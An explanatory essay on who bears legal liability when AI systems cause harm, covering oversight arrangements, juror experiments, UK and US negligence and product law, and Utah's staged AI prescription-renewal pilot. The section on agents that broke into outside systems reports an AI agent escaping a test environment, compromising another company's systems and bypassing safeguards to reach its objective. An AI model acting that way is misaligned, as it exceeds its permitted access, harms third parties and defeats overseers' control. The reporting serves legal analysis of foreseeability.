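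Suppose a system helps choose a medicine's dose. A pharmacist who can only accept or reject one dose is a trivial monitor, and one who picks from three doses performs an endpoint action. If the system first asks about the patient's kidneys, then about a symptom, and uses each answer in its calculation, the interaction is involved. The authors think only this last type has the full potential for what the law calls "meaningful" or "effective" oversight, because the human can influence the reasoning before it is complete.

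These types don't correspond to the oversight stages. From January to March the clinic's pharmacist approved every renewal, so the oversight was human-in-the-loop. But if the pharmacist could only approve or refuse, it counts as trivial monitoring under the model, just like the arrangement from April to September. The model also leaves out a difference that is more important for judging the pharmacist's inaction, which is what happens when the human does nothing. In March an unopened renewal was not sent, whereas in September it went out after an hour.

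The model also treats the person as an abstract function, and the authors acknowledge that people don't work like that. Mathematically, answering twenty yes-or-no questions can be equivalent to choosing once from a list of about a million options, but nobody can read the list. They therefore add five categories of failure, which they apply to the Uber crash:

| Where the failure lies | What went wrong in the Uber crash |
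|---|---|
| The machine | It didn't recognise a jaywalking pedestrian |
| The process and workflow | It expected constant readiness and left almost no time to react |
| The interface between human and machine | The set-up allowed the driver to watch a video |
| The human | The driver was inattentive |
| Outside circumstances | The law didn't hold the company to account afterwards |

Only the driver's inattention was within the driver's control. The last item differs from the other failures because it happened after the crash and so could not have caused it. The categories began as observations from ethics consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022, which were then compared with the literature. An investigator can use them as a checklist, but they don't show how often each failure occurs.

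The paper also finds what it calls an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a system and attributing responsibility. In an involved interaction, the questions and answers reveal what the system was working on at each point, which makes its output easier to explain. But they also mix the human's contributions with the machine's, so it is harder to tell whose decision caused the failure. With trivial monitoring, the human's role is clear, but the machine's reasoning remains a single black box.

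"Unavoidable" seems too strong. If the pharmacist typed the wrong weight and the log shows that the dose followed from it, the same record explains the mistake and identifies who made it. The trade-off is more convincing for a long exchange in which many small answers each moved the result a little. The clarity of trivial monitoring can also be misleading, because a court can know who pressed the button without knowing whether that person had any chance of noticing the problem.

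### How jurors judge a human who disagrees with the machine

In the United States, a jury often decides whether a professional was careless, and several experiments have tested how jurors react when the professional had AI advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a malpractice case. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so the physicians represented the people who in practice decide such cases there.

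The case concerned a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The average ratings, arranged by the dose the patient received, were:

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
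|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.16 | about 6.1 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The Americans rated the doctor's decision 0.42 points more reasonable when it agreed with the AI's advice, whether the dose was standard or nonstandard. In Germany, agreement made a clear difference to physicians only when the dose was nonstandard, and to the public only when it was standard. Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who departed from standard care against the AI's advice. Even that doctor scored above the middle of the scale, so the ratings show that some decisions seemed less reasonable than others, but not that a jury would have found the doctor liable.

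The effect was larger in a 2025 study of radiologists. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 people judged two hypothetical lawsuits over a missed abnormality, a brain bleed and a finding in the chest. The researchers assigned participants at random to five conditions, one without AI and four that varied what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rate. In the brain-bleed case, these shares sided with the patient:

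- just over 56% when there was no AI;
- half when the AI had missed the bleed too;
- nearly three quarters when the AI had found it;
- one third when the AI had missed it and participants knew how often its "nothing found" results were wrong.

The AI's answer changed the verdict even though the radiologist missed the same bleed each time. This can be rational, because a correct warning gives the radiologist a reason to look again, and someone who ignores it may be more careless than someone who never received one. But jurors also know that the bleed was there. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how difficult it is to excuse a missed abnormality once even lay jurors can see it on the image. Seeing the AI's error rates reminds jurors that the AI can be wrong too.

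The same team then tested whether the radiologist's routine matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who overrode a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the warning, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found a breach of duty, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then with it. Reading the scan twice takes more time and the patient suffers the same injury, but the first reading shows that the radiologist formed an independent opinion. The medical news site AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading the scan twice would also help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

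Participants in such studies decide from a short text, without hearing witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, so the percentages are a poor forecast of real verdicts. The direction of the effect is still worrying. If professionals face the most liability for overriding a correct machine, they have a reason to go along with it, and the threat of liability then encourages the automation bias that oversight is supposed to correct. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, makes a similar point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, adding that this caution leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients.

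The clinic's pharmacist made the opposite mistake and let a wrong output through. In the most similar condition, the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed, and half the participants still blamed the radiologist, so agreeing with the faulty AI gave the radiologist little protection. But the comparison is loose, because the radiologist examined the scan and reached a conclusion, while the pharmacist may never have opened the renewal.

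### The pharmacist's hour

The clinic's policy gave the pharmacist one hour to stop a renewal, but the time available to review it depended on how many others were waiting. Suppose the system issues 300 renewals in an eight-hour day, and comparing each one with the patient's record takes 60 seconds. If the pharmacist does nothing else, they have 28,800 ÷ 300 = 96 seconds for each renewal.

| Situation | Seconds per renewal | Share the pharmacist could check |
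|---|---|---|
| Steady flow, no other work | 96 | All |
| Steady flow, half the time on other work | 48 | 80% |
| 100 renewals in one hour, no other work | 36 | 60% |
| 100 renewals in one hour, half the time on other work | 18 | 30% |

If renewals arrived steadily and the pharmacist had no other duties, failing to open the one in question would be hard to excuse. In a busy hour with patients at the counter, even a perfectly diligent pharmacist would have let 70 out of 100 through unseen. The court therefore needs to know how many renewals were waiting during that hour, since the daily average could hide a busy period.

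The Hand formula also gives different results for the pharmacist and the clinic. If one unchecked renewal in 100,000 leads to a $1,000,000 injury, a check would prevent half of these injuries, and a pharmacist costs $60 an hour, then a one-minute check costs $1 and prevents an expected loss of $5. Hiring more pharmacists would therefore be worthwhile for the clinic. The pharmacist on duty can't hire anyone, so the burden of checking one renewal is leaving another unchecked. If both carry the same risk, choosing one over the other doesn't reduce the expected loss.

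Some renewals are riskier than others, though. A reasonable pharmacist who couldn't check everything would start with the medicines that do the most harm when something is wrong, such as blood thinners, and would tell the manager that the rest were going out unchecked. If the renewal on 28 September was for a blood thinner and the pharmacist spent the hour on skin creams, the patient has a good case that the pharmacist was careless, even though the queue was too long. If it was for a medicine that rarely causes trouble, and the pharmacist had already complained about the workload, the case against the pharmacist is weak, and the complaint is evidence against the clinic.

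The patient must also show that a check would have revealed the mistake. If the allergy was on the first screen, a one-minute check would have been enough to find it. If the only sign of danger was in a hospital letter that the system didn't display, a careful pharmacist would probably have let the renewal go out too, so the pharmacist's failure to look didn't cause the injury.

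## Liability when no human was watching

If the clinic's system had issued the wrong renewal in October, nobody could have stopped it, so the patient couldn't accuse the pharmacist of inattention. The patient would need another defendant and a legal reason why that defendant should pay. These are the main options:

| Route | Usual defendant | What the claimant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Developer or deployer | A duty of care, carelessness in designing, testing or deploying the system, and foreseeable harm as a result |
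| Product liability | Manufacturer | That the system is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused damage the law covers |
| False statement | Organisation that uses the system to communicate | That the organisation made or adopted the statement and was careless about its truth, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it |
| Non-delegable duty | Hospital, school or employer | That the duty covered the task, and that whoever performed it was careless |
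| Statute that names a responsible party | Insurer, owner or manufacturer | Whatever the statute requires, sometimes only that the system caused the accident |

### Why the system can't be the employee

If a human assistant had carelessly issued the renewal, the clinic would be vicariously liable. The same claim fails when software issues it, because vicarious liability requires a wrong committed by another legal person. An AI system isn't a legal person and owes nobody a duty of care, so it can't commit such a wrong.

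Mishcon de Reya's *AI & liability* (2026) points out that a customer may have nobody to sue if an AI system gives them a wrong answer directly and the company itself took reasonable care. A company is vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI negligently, but not for the system's own answers to customers.

American law has the same limit. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that US courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in ways nobody anticipated.

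Agency law still offers a useful analogy. A principal, the person for whom an agent acts, is liable for their own carelessness in choosing, instructing or supervising the agent. A court could apply a similar standard to a company that gives an AI system access to its bank account without a spending limit. But the claimant must prove more than in an ordinary employment case, because they must trace the harm to a careless decision by a person or company, such as releasing the system without enough testing.

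### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

The most detailed guidance on these questions in English law is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published on 7 July 2026. The UKJT promotes the use of English law for new technology. Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce legal statement on AI harms* (2026) explains that Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, chairs the UKJT and that the Ministry of Justice supports it.

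The statement isn't binding, and Mills & Reeve quote its own warning that nobody should rely on it in particular circumstances. Judges may follow it anyway. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, notes that courts have widely cited the UKJT's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. (Whittaker was a member of the expert group that supported the drafters.)

The UKJT defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning that its output is hard to predict from the input, its reasoning is opaque, and its user has limited control over the result. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) notes that these features matter, rather than any particular architecture, such as a language model. Autonomy in this sense doesn't depend on the stage of oversight, so the clinic's system was as autonomous in March, when the pharmacist approved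 every renewal, as it was in October.

The statement covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. Its main conclusion is that existing law can deal with most such harm without a special regime for AI. If the parties have a contract, it will usually determine who pays. Otherwise, most claims will be for negligence.

The UKJT treats a system's autonomous acts differently from misuse by a third party. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the UKJT's comparison with a knife manufacturer, who knows that criminals may misuse knives but generally isn't liable when they do. The criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation between the manufacturer and the injury. Similarly, a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse.

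The UKJT concludes that the developer, the deployer or both are "highly likely" to be liable for harm caused by an autonomous act, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. An autonomous act resembles a human decision, but if it broke the chain of causation in the same way, the victim might have nobody left to sue, whereas a stabbing victim can at least sue the criminal. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* adds that much depends on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely somebody supervised it or should have.

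Freshfields and Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) both place the UKJT's "highly likely" conclusion in its discussion of causation. The conclusion therefore probably means only that the system's autonomy doesn't break the chain of causation, not that the claimant can skip the other elements of negligence. The UKJT also accepts that when nobody was at fault, the loss generally stays with the victim unless a contract or product liability law shifts it. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UKJT acknowledges that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy without developing the law.

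### Negligence before the system acted

Suppose an AI agent controls the appliances in a home and turns on the stove while the resident is asleep. Something near the burner catches fire and the resident suffers burns. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, gives this example of harm with no human involved at the time. The resident could accuse:

- the designer of letting the agent heat a burner without checking that anyone was in the kitchen;
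- the developer of never testing what the agent does at night;
- the company that installed the agent of connecting it to a stove with no automatic cut-off.

All three decisions came before the fire, when somebody had time to think about the danger. (Whether anyone should have removed human oversight in the first place is a separate accusation.)

The duty of care is easier to establish against a company with a narrow product. In the UKJT's example, the developer of a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. The developer of a general-purpose model is less likely to owe one, because customers can use the model in so many ways that the developer may not have foreseen the use that caused harm.

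The claimant also has to show that more care would have prevented the harm, which is difficult if nobody can reconstruct why the system acted. Besides adverse inferences from missing records, the UKJT suggests that experts could run simulations with different inputs or safeguards. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) adds that when several careless parties contribute to one harm, a court can hold a party liable for a "material contribution" even if no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. Suppose three factories, one of them run by an AI system, carelessly release equal amounts of waste into a river, and any two releases would have been enough to kill the fish. Each owner can argue that the fish would have died without their factory's waste, but a court can still hold that owner liable.

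These methods won't help in every case. According to the Law Gazette, the statement warns that "liability gaps" may emerge where claimants can't prove what caused an autonomous system's decision.

### Must anyone foresee the exact act?

The UKJT's exception refers to acts "of the kind in question" rather than the exact act. If the exact act had to be foreseeable, the exception would protect almost every developer, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do. English courts have long taken a similar approach to harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and a freak explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, so the House of Lords allowed the claim.

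It is difficult to decide how broadly to define the kind of accident that must be foreseeable. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover fell into a vat of molten liquid. A chemical reaction that nobody knew about made the liquid erupt a minute or two later, and it burned a worker. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and rejected the claim. The judges could instead have classed both events as "burns from hot liquid", and the worker would have won.

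The clinic's renewal could produce the same argument. "The system harmed a patient" is so broad that it would make almost anything foreseeable. "The system misread an abbreviation in a scanned letter" is so narrow that the developer would nearly always escape liability. "The system renewed a medicine that the patient's record ruled out" lies between the two and is specific enough to suggest a precaution, such as checking each renewal against the record. Whether a description suggests a precaution is a reasonable test for the right level of detail, since foreseeability is required so that the law demands only precautions somebody could have thought of.

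Abungu examines the same problem in American law, where a lack of foreseeability can defeat a claim at three points. Judges decide whether the defendant owed a duty, while juries usually decide whether the defendant breached it and whether the harm was too remote. For breach, most state courts don't require the exact injury to be foreseeable. If two people drive home equally drunk, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers, both are equally negligent. Remoteness depends more on the particular victim and events, but some courts have been generous to plaintiffs. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court considered the death foreseeable.

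Abungu sees duty as the main obstacle. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, but courts in states such as New York look closely at the particular facts. If a hospital's scheduling agent gave a heart patient too low a priority and the patient died, the developer could argue that no one could have predicted how the agent's planning would interact with the hospital's data. The judge might then dismiss the case before a jury heard it. Abungu proposes that judges accept that misuse, misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) and malfunction of autonomous agents can foreseeably injure people. The proposal covers only personal injury claims against developers.

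Abungu's justification is that developers choose to make opaque systems, often because these perform better, and shouldn't benefit from the resulting unpredictability. This is only partly convincing, because Abungu also describes how far researchers are from interpreting large models, so a developer may have no equally capable transparent design to choose. But the developer can still choose where to release an opaque system and what to let it control.

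Some scholars object that liability for unforeseeable harm doesn't make anyone more careful. Abungu answers that compensation matters too, and that developers might respond with general precautions such as more transparent models. The proposal also leaves the jury to decide whether the harm was too remote, so a developer could still argue that the chain of events was too strange. More claimants would reach a jury, but they wouldn't be guaranteed to win.

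### AI agents that broke into outside systems

According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an agent had escaped from a controlled environment during cyber security tests. The agent reached the internet and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, an AI platform, to achieve its assigned objective. In November, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

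OpenAI called its incident unprecedented, which a defendant could use as evidence that nobody had foreseen it. The exact route out of the test environment may well have been unforeseeable, but a company that tests an agent's hacking ability in a closed environment has already recognised the kind of harm that could follow if the agent gets out. An agent that breaks into another company's systems while doing ordinary bookkeeping would be a harder case, especially if it has drifted from its task in Yao's sense.

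*Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) supports this reasoning. Young offenders on a training exercise escaped while their supervisors were allegedly asleep, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable, even though the offenders had made their own decisions, because leaving them unsupervised near boats was very likely to result in this sort of damage.

Whether harm was foreseeable also depends on when it happened. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), anaesthetic paralysed two patients in 1947 after disinfectant had seeped into it through invisible cracks in the glass. Nobody then knew of the danger, so the hospital wasn't negligent, though it would have been if it had done the same after the risk became known. By this reasoning, a developer could more easily have argued that a break-in was unforeseeable before the first one was publicised than it can now,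 and each reported incident makes that argument harder for the next defendant.

The victim might find it harder to show that the loss is recoverable than that it was foreseeable. The loss from a break-in often consists of the cost of investigating it and the business lost meanwhile, and courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss between strangers. A company whose data the agent destroyed might have a stronger claim, but courts disagree about whether data count as property.

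### When the software is a product

Product liability doesn't require the claimant to prove carelessness, but the claimant first has to show that the system is a product. In the UKJT's view, Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only as part of something physical. On that view, the Act covers the software in a robot but probably not a cloud-based prescription service. The EU's 2024 directive would cover both.

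The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes to close this gap by bringing software and AI systems into the definition of a product and creating a rebuttable presumption of defect for cases with exceptional problems of proof. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and the final report is due in late 2027, so any change in the law is some way off.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a US federal judge allowed product liability claims over a companion chatbot to proceed as far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling didn't establish that the design was defective.

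The absence of a human can also help to prove a defect. A stove controller with no automatic cut-off may be safe enough if a person watches it, but may not be if it runs all night unsupervised.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and chatbot statements

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It said customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The chatbot also linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and the airline refused a partial refund.

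Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot gave a passenger, Moffatt. In 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected what it understood as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

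This decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. The tribunal also didn't face the hardest question about agents, because the airline had put the chatbot on its website to answer customer queries of this kind. Enyo Law notes that there is no English authority on whether an AI can make a statement "on behalf" of a legal person. The UKJT expects courts to attribute a chatbot's statements to a business that presents it as communicating with its authority. Courts are less likely to do so if the business clearly warns that nobody has reviewed the answers.

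In defamation, by contrast, human review can increase the risk of liability, because someone who reviews an AI system's text before publication is more likely to count as its publisher. A company that avoids review for this reason would still be taking a risk, because the UKJT also expects companies that deliberately use AI to publish in the course of business to be liable as publishers.

### Duties that cannot be delegated

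Some organisations owe a duty that they can't discharge by handing the work to someone else. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the UKJT's example of an NHS Trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the Trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer, though it can claim a contribution from the developer afterwards.

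Non-delegable duties of care are rare. The leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a pupil suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson that an independent contractor had arranged. The Supreme Court held that the education authority would be liable if those running the lesson had been negligent, because the pupil was vulnerable, was in the school's care and had no control over whom the school used. In *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), the Court of Appeal applied the same principle to the owner of a dental practice that used self-employed dentists, so the duty isn't limited to large public hospitals.

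It is unclear how far this helps someone harmed by an AI system. Mishcon de Reya understand the UKJT to mean that the organisation is likely to be liable even if it wasn't negligent in allowing the use of AI. But *Woodland* still requires carelessness by somebody other than the system itself. If the developer was careless, the patient can recover damages from the Trust. If the tool failed although everyone had taken reasonable care, the Trust has a good argument that it met its duty to the patient, which was only to ensure that reasonable care was taken.

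### California's AB 316

California has rejected the "AI did it" defence by statute. Governor Newsom signed Assembly Bill 316 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not assert that it "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still use any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can argue that somebody else shares the fault. Amendments in September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on these defences, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

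In the stove example, the developer could not argue that the agent made its own decision and that the company is therefore not responsible. It could argue that:

- a faulty switch, not the agent, turned on the burner;
- no reasonable developer could have foreseen this kind of act;
- the resident had disabled the safety cut-off.

Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which is fair because AB 316 doesn't create liability. A claimant must still prove negligence, a defect or some other legal ground. The law brings California close to the UKJT's position that autonomy doesn't break the chain of causation, but that unforeseeability may still defeat the claim.

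Courts will have trouble with arguments such as a developer's claim that an act was unforeseeable because the agent worked out the method by itself. This claim is allowed as evidence about foreseeability, but it is very close to the forbidden defence that the agent acted independently. A judge could let the jury hear how the agent behaved and instruct jurors not to treat its independence as a reason to excuse the developer.

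### Laws that name the responsible party in advance

Legislators can avoid much of this argument by deciding beforehand who is responsible for the machine. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually expected to be the manufacturer or software developer. This company is responsible for keeping the vehicle up to the legal standard for driving itself. It must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing the vehicle and responding to problems.

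These two roles mainly concern regulation, and the government can fine a company that fails in them. The 2018 statute covers compensation by making the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer, so the insurer, which has experts and time, handles the difficult questions about software.

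American states have chosen different parties:

- A 2017 Texas statute treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator, but only for the purpose of traffic law.
- Florida treats the automated driving system itself as the operator while it is engaged.
- Michigan requires manufacturers that run certain automated fleets to assume liability for incidents in which the driving system is at fault.

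Florida calls the machine the driver, but software can't pay a fine or damages, so somebody still has to identify a person or company to hold liable. The Texas rule names someone who can pay, but it doesn't determine who compensates an injured pedestrian. Michigan's rule does, though a court still has to decide what it means for a driving system to be "at fault".

Software agents have no general liability rule comparable to the one for cars. A car has a registered owner and compulsory insurance, while an agent can use one company's model and another company's application and run on a user's laptop.

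### What courts have decided so far

No court appears to have ruled on whether a developer or deployer must pay damages for something an AI agent did on its own initiative. Whittaker wrote in 2026 that very few AI liability cases had reached the courts.

The closest decisions concern slightly different situations. *Moffatt* was about a chatbot's answer to a customer. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue Workday, whose software screened candidates, on the theory that the company itself, not its software, was the employers' agent.

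In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), two trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price without any human involvement. To decide whether one side had known that the other was making a mistake, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew between writing the program and the time of the trades. That method worked because the programs were deterministic, meaning they always did what their instructions required. A language model has no programmer who chose its response to each situation, so a court couldn't simply apply the same method to it.

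### The clinic's renewal in October

If the clinic's system issued the wrong renewal in October, neither the clinic nor the developer could plausibly call the error unforeseeable. The system had one narrow task, and the clinic was checking 5% of its renewals afterwards because some might be wrong. In California, AB 316 would also prevent both from using the system's autonomy as a defense.

The patient would still need a ground for liability. If the developer's careless testing caused the mistake, the patient could sue the developer for negligence. In England, the clinic might be liable for the same carelessness if it owed a non-delegable duty, as the dental practice did. In an EU country, the patient might also have a claim under the 2024 directive. If the clinic had falsely told the patient in a message that a pharmacist had checked the prescription, the patient could base a claim on that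 too.

The patient is worst off when an English clinic uses cloud software and both the clinic and the developer took reasonable care. Under the UKJT's reading of the present law, the patient would have no product claim, and nobody would be at fault. Unless a contract provided otherwise, the patient would bear the whole $1,000,000 loss.

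## Liability for the decision to reduce oversight

The patient can also argue that the clinic was careless to stop requiring the pharmacist's approval. In April, the clinic decided to send out renewals unless the pharmacist objected, and in October it decided to send them out without human review. A court can judge both decisions by asking what a reasonable clinic would have done, given what it knew at the time. If either change was careless, the clinic can be liable even if the pharmacist did everything possible under the new arrangement.

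Relaxing oversight can be reasonable, because approval takes time and delay can also harm patients. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of the AI company Doctronic, claims in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that patients not taking their medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulties in getting the prescription account for about 30% of the problem. Pavelle has a product to sell, but a court weighing a precaution should count the harm it causes.

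### What a court would ask about the decision

- Who decided? A medical director who studied the error records is in a better position than a manager who wanted a shorter queue. If an update changed the default and nobody at the clinic noticed, the decision was the developer's, though the clinic may have been careless in not reading the release notes.
- On what performance data? A low refusal rate could mean that the system is reliable or that the overseer had stopped reading. The clinic could find out which by slipping some deliberately wrong renewals into the queue.
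- For which cases? Good results with skin creams don't justify releasing blood thinners without approval.
- With what means of going back? Somebody should have decided beforehand which results would bring approval back, and kept enough staff to do it.
- Whom did they tell? An overseer who doesn't know that silence now means consent will treat an unopened renewal as one that is still waiting. An insurer or a regulator may also have relied on the old arrangement.

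The patient must still prove that the old arrangement would have prevented the injury. It probably would have if the pharmacist used to catch eight in ten mistakes of this kind. If the pharmacist caught only three in ten, the same renewal would probably have gone out in March too, and the change didn't cause the harm. A clinic whose oversight was already poor can therefore have a better defence to this accusation, although the patient could reply that the clinic should have improved the approval step long before.

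### Graduated autonomy

Under graduated autonomy, a deployer first approves every act, then relaxes approval step by step as the system proves reliable. Drug trials similarly start with a few closely watched patients and move to larger groups later. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for a "cautious, graduated rollout, as in clinical trials" when researchers study AI's effects on mental health. Their companion report on AI agents includes validated deployment, interruptibility and human oversight among its ten principles, and concludes that no single company can ensure that an agent is reliable. The deployer sees how the agent performs in its own business, while the developer knows what the last update changed, so a careful decision to relax approval often needs information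 from both.

Each step in reducing oversight should leave a record of the results that justified it, and a court can examine that record. However, those results come from a period when a human was still catching mistakes, so they are weak evidence of how quickly anyone would notice a mistake once oversight is reduced.

### What 250 reviews without a mistake can prove

Suppose doctors review 250 of a system's acts and find no mistakes. If the true error rate is p and the acts are independent of each other, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^250. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

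(1 − p)^250 = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.2%

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of clean reviews: 3 ÷ 250 = 1.2%. The result doesn't mean that the system makes a mistake 1.2% of the time, only that the reviews can't rule out a rate that high with the usual confidence. At the clinic's assumed 300 renewals a day, the difference between zero and the upper bound is considerable:

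| Reviews without a mistake | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Mistakes this would allow at 300 renewals a day |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.6 a day |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.7 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 in about 33 days |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 in about 333 days |

The last row corresponds to one mistake in 100,000, and the clinic would need 1,000 working days to collect that many reviews. A clinic can't realistically wait that long, so a decision to relax approval has to depend on how bad a mistake would be and how soon somebody could correct it, as well as on the count.

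The bound also assumes that the reviewers notice every mistake. If they notice only half, the bound for 250 cases with no mistakes found rises to about 2.4%. It applies only to cases like those reviewed, and to the version of the software that handled them.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah has put a staged programme of this kind into practice. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system take part in medical decisions about prescription renewals. The patient photographs the old label, and Doctronic's system checks the prescription record and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It may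 not prescribe controlled substances, start a new medicine or change a dose.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed in October 2025 despite the title. It sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | When a doctor reviews the renewal | Doctor's oversight stage |
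|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Before it goes to the pharmacy | Human-in-the-loop |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Afterwards, in every case | Human-out-of-the-loop |
| 3 | All later ones | Afterwards, in 5–10% of cases each month | Human-out-of-the-loop |

In the later phases, the pharmacist who dispenses the medicine can still stop a renewal. The agreement requires Doctronic to mark its renewals as coming from an AI system, and the pharmacist can refer any of them to one of the company's doctors.

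The first threshold was too low for a programme covering about 190 drugs, since 250 patients would have meant little more than one renewal for each drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a group of medicines now advances only after 250 prescriptions within that group, and only if the office approves. The state also removed butalbital, a headache drug, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the programme.

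A second weakness is that the agreement sets no pass mark for what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system. The state's pilots for acne treatment and physical therapy have stricter rules. Doctors can stop approving those systems' prescriptions in advance only after they have agreed with the AI in at least 95% of cases and the system has missed no "hard stops", conditions that forbid it to continue. A severe adverse event brings back full human review. These rules provide for returning to closer oversight much better than the state's general power to cancel the programme does.

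A pass mark also needs a rule for counting, as the first five months of results show. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the rest, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second doctor then reviewed these cases, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Doctronic would therefore fail a 95% pass mark by the first count but pass it by the second. The second count could only improve the result, because renewals approved by the first doctor didn't get a second review. But the first count may understate the system's accuracy, since a request for more information isn't necessarily a mistake by the system. The reviewers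 were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review.

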